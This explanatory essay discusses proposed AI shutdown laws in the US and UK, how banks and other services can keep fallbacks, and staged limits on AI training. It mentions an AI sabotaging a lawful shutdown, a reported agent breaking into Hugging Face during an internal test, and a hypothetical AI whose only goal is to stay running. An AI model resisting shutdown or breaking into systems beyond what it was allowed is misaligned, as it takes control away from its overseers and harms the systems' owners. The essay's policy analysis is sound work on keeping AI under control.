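Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Companies would have to be able to suspend individual accounts, end all access and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

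Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a cut after an AI incident. Unintended behaviour counts as an incident if it kills at least ten people or does at least 100 million dollars of economic damage. Sabotaging a lawful shutdown also counts, as does pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. That last category is very broad, since it could include an AI agent that misunderstands an instruction.

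The bill addresses services that depend on AI in three places. When the department writes its rules, it must consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or to an earlier version of the system. It must also consider whether a cut could disrupt critical infrastructure. After an order, the company must tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them.

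These protections are weak. The department must consider backups but doesn't have to require them, and the bill doesn't require a hospital or bank to have one. The two considerations also apply to the rules, not to an emergency order. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but that requirement doesn't mention the harm the shutdown would do, so an official could comply with the law and still cause more damage than the AI had.

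Other parts of the bill would make a cut less damaging. They suggest measures to take before a complete shutdown, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities. The company must preserve the model so it can restart the service later. It can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, although asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

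A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That might not deter a company that earned $50 billion a year from its models, or about $137 million a day, but the government could also ask a court to intervene.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that companies don't offer to others, so it might not have covered the break-in. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January 2027, after which someone would have to reintroduce it.

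*Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes two later bills with similar aims. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency develop standards for controlling AI agents. The other bill is the AI Emergency Button Act, which the Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced on 24 September.

The Labour politician Alex Sobel proposed a broader power in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. A minister could shut down entire data centres, or only the AI systems in them, if AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment covers AI that many people or providers of essential services can use, and losing these systems would do the most harm. It would require data centres to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills, but it wouldn't require the minister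 to consider how a shutdown would affect those services.

IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, proposed similar powers. According to a BBC report in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government rejected the idea because a British block would not stop people from developing or misusing the models elsewhere. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". The rejection came in September.

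This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to control AI worldwide. It is less convincing for an emergency in a British data centre, where stopping one faulty system could protect the power grid whatever happens abroad. In October the government proposed its own amendment, which would help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

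### Preparing the people who depend on AI

None of these proposals would give a hospital a way to work without AI. Customers have to prepare for that themselves, as European banks are already required to do in part.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. A bank must have a documented exit plan for every outside technology service that supports an important function, and it must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the bank would move its data and work to another supplier or bring them in-house. The contract must require the old supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period. A bank that rents an AI model to check loan applications would normally have to meet these requirements.

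DORA is designed mainly for cases where a supplier fails or the relationship with it breaks down. If a government orders an AI company to stop serving customers tonight, the company has to obey, even if its contracts promise a transition period. A bank whose plan takes six months to carry out would be without the model for most of that time. For AI that does urgent work, banks need an alternative that is already running.

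A bank can keep a backup ready by sending a tenth of its AI work to a second supplier every day. Staff then learn how the second model behaves, and daily use confirms that the software connection works. The bank should also reserve extra capacity with that supplier, since other customers will want the same replacement on the day the first supplier is cut off. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that some companies are also asking AI suppliers for kill-switch-like capabilities in their contracts.

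Human skills need practice. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in navigation by the stars around 2000 and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. The Academy could restore the training because some people still knew how to teach it.

Staff can keep a skill by using it on a small share of the real work, so an employer need not pay people to sit idle. Suppose an insurance office can settle 100 claims a day with AI but only 40 by hand. If staff handle one claim in fifty by hand, the office still settles about 97 a day, a loss of 3 per cent. It would still be much slower if the AI stopped, but it would always have people who remember how to do the work.

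Rehearsals show whether these measures work. Netflix has for years used a program that randomly switches off some of its servers during working hours, so that engineers find weaknesses while they are at their desks. A tax office could similarly turn off its AI for one announced day each year. It would lose at most about 0.4 per cent of its annual work, and officials would learn which tasks stop. The office and the AI company would then both have a measured figure for the losses from a short cut-off, and the company might take the next threat more seriously. Some problems take weeks to appear, so the office should also occasionally run a longer rehearsal in a single department.

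The case of the aluminium company Norsk Hydro suggests that such preparation strengthens a bargaining position. In March 2019 criminals locked its computers and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay, partly because it had backups of its data and its staff could run many plants by hand. Even with these fallbacks, the attack cost it around 70 million dollars.

### Starting with growth

A sender can also cut in stages, starting with what nobody depends on yet. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a Senate bill from March 2026, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Builders and investors would lose money, but existing services would continue.

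The next step might be to stop an AI company from taking on new customers. Germany's financial regulator did something similar in 2021, when it limited the online bank N26 to 50,000 new customers a month because the bank's checks against money laundering were too weak. Existing customers kept their accounts. N26 improved its checks, and the regulator lifted the limit in 2024.

After that, a government could reduce non-essential use. With AI at 10 per cent of costs and the elasticity of 0.5 assumed earlier, cutting its supply by a fifth lowers output by 2.4 per cent, and cutting it by four fifths lowers output by 29 per cent. The loss would be smaller still if the cut fell on the least valuable uses. But an operator can spare hospitals only if someone has listed beforehand which customers are hospitals, much as Anthropic needed to know its users' nationality in June 2026.

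*The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, sets out the most detailed proposal of this kind. Governments would agree to ban training new models with more than a set amount of computing. They would move AI chips into monitored data centres, except for small clusters, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade. Companies could keep running existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous.

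The plan relies on large training projects being much easier to find and stop than the computers that run finished models. Training a leading model may require 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a single small cluster can run it afterwards. Barnett thinks this approach would do less political and material harm because the tax office would keep its current model and lose only the improvements it expected from the next one. Investors would still lose money, since they have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving.

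Barnett wants to prevent dangerous AI, but a limit on training could also serve as a threat in bargaining with companies. Suppose a government stopped one company from training new models while its competitors continued. Customers would lose nothing at first and could switch whenever a competitor's model became better. The company would face losing most of its business within a year or two. Few other cuts would do so much harm to the target with so little harm to the country imposing them. The threat would not work on an AI system whose only goal is to stay in operation, because a training limit would leave it running.

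Limits on training also become harder to maintain over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a project that needs 50,000 chips today would need about 200 in five years. At the fastest, it would need about 14 in two. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller groups of chips. If they couldn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. That would also stop the existing services the plan was meant to keep running.

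The plan changes even more once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett includes in this category any model that can speed up AI research enough to help build a more dangerous successor. Neither stopping further training nor promising to delete such a model removes it. The largest openly available models take up around a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Companies make many copies during training, and no one knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

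Governments would then have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. They might allow only approved models on monitored chips, which could perhaps let the tax office keep its service. But they would have to watch even small clusters, and if the dangerous model had leaked to the public, it could become practically impossible to stop everyone from using it. Barnett therefore argues for tracking chips and developing monitoring now, because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late. This is a reasonable precaution, though governments would have to pay for equipment and inspectors before agreeing on what danger would justify using them.

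### Who pays for the fallback

A fallback costs money every year and may never be used. Suppose the insurance office employs ten extra people, at 80,000 dollars a year each, who can settle claims without AI. If the AI were cut off for a month, they would reduce the office's losses from 10 million dollars to 4 million. Spending 800,000 dollars a year to save 6 million makes sense only if the chance of such a cutoff is above about 13 per cent a year. Many companies would estimate a lower chance and not hire the extra people.

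That calculation leaves out two benefits of keeping a fallback. The office can negotiate a better price if its AI supplier knows it could leave. The fallback also makes the government's threats more believable, because fewer customers will ask for an exemption. Companies will tend to keep less fallback than the country needs, because each pays the full cost of its own but shares the second benefit with the whole country.

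A company that keeps those ten people may also lose business to one that doesn't. A rule for everyone in the industry, such as DORA for banks in the EU, removes most of this disadvantage, but a national or regional rule can't protect an exporter whose foreign competitors face no such rule. Governments might therefore do better to pay for some of the fallback and concentrate on hospitals, payment systems and power grids, because these mostly serve domestic users and their failure would do the most harm.

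A narrow cut can also be too weak. An AI company might accept a year without new customers if the dispute concerns something it values more, as Anthropic accepted the loss of its Pentagon work. Small steps, like those in Schelling's advice on partial threats, help only if the target believes larger ones will follow, so the sender still needs a fallback good enough for it to withstand the later steps. If an AI system is already doing serious damage, there may be no time to escalate gradually.

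Having several suppliers doesn't help if a shared flaw forces all their models to stop at once, and an earlier version of the same model may well have the flaw too. A customer can reduce this risk by choosing suppliers that differ as much as possible and keeping some older software that doesn't use AI. For work that can't wait, such as dispensing medicine in a hospital, the only safe fallback is one that needs no AI model, and someone has to pay to maintain it.
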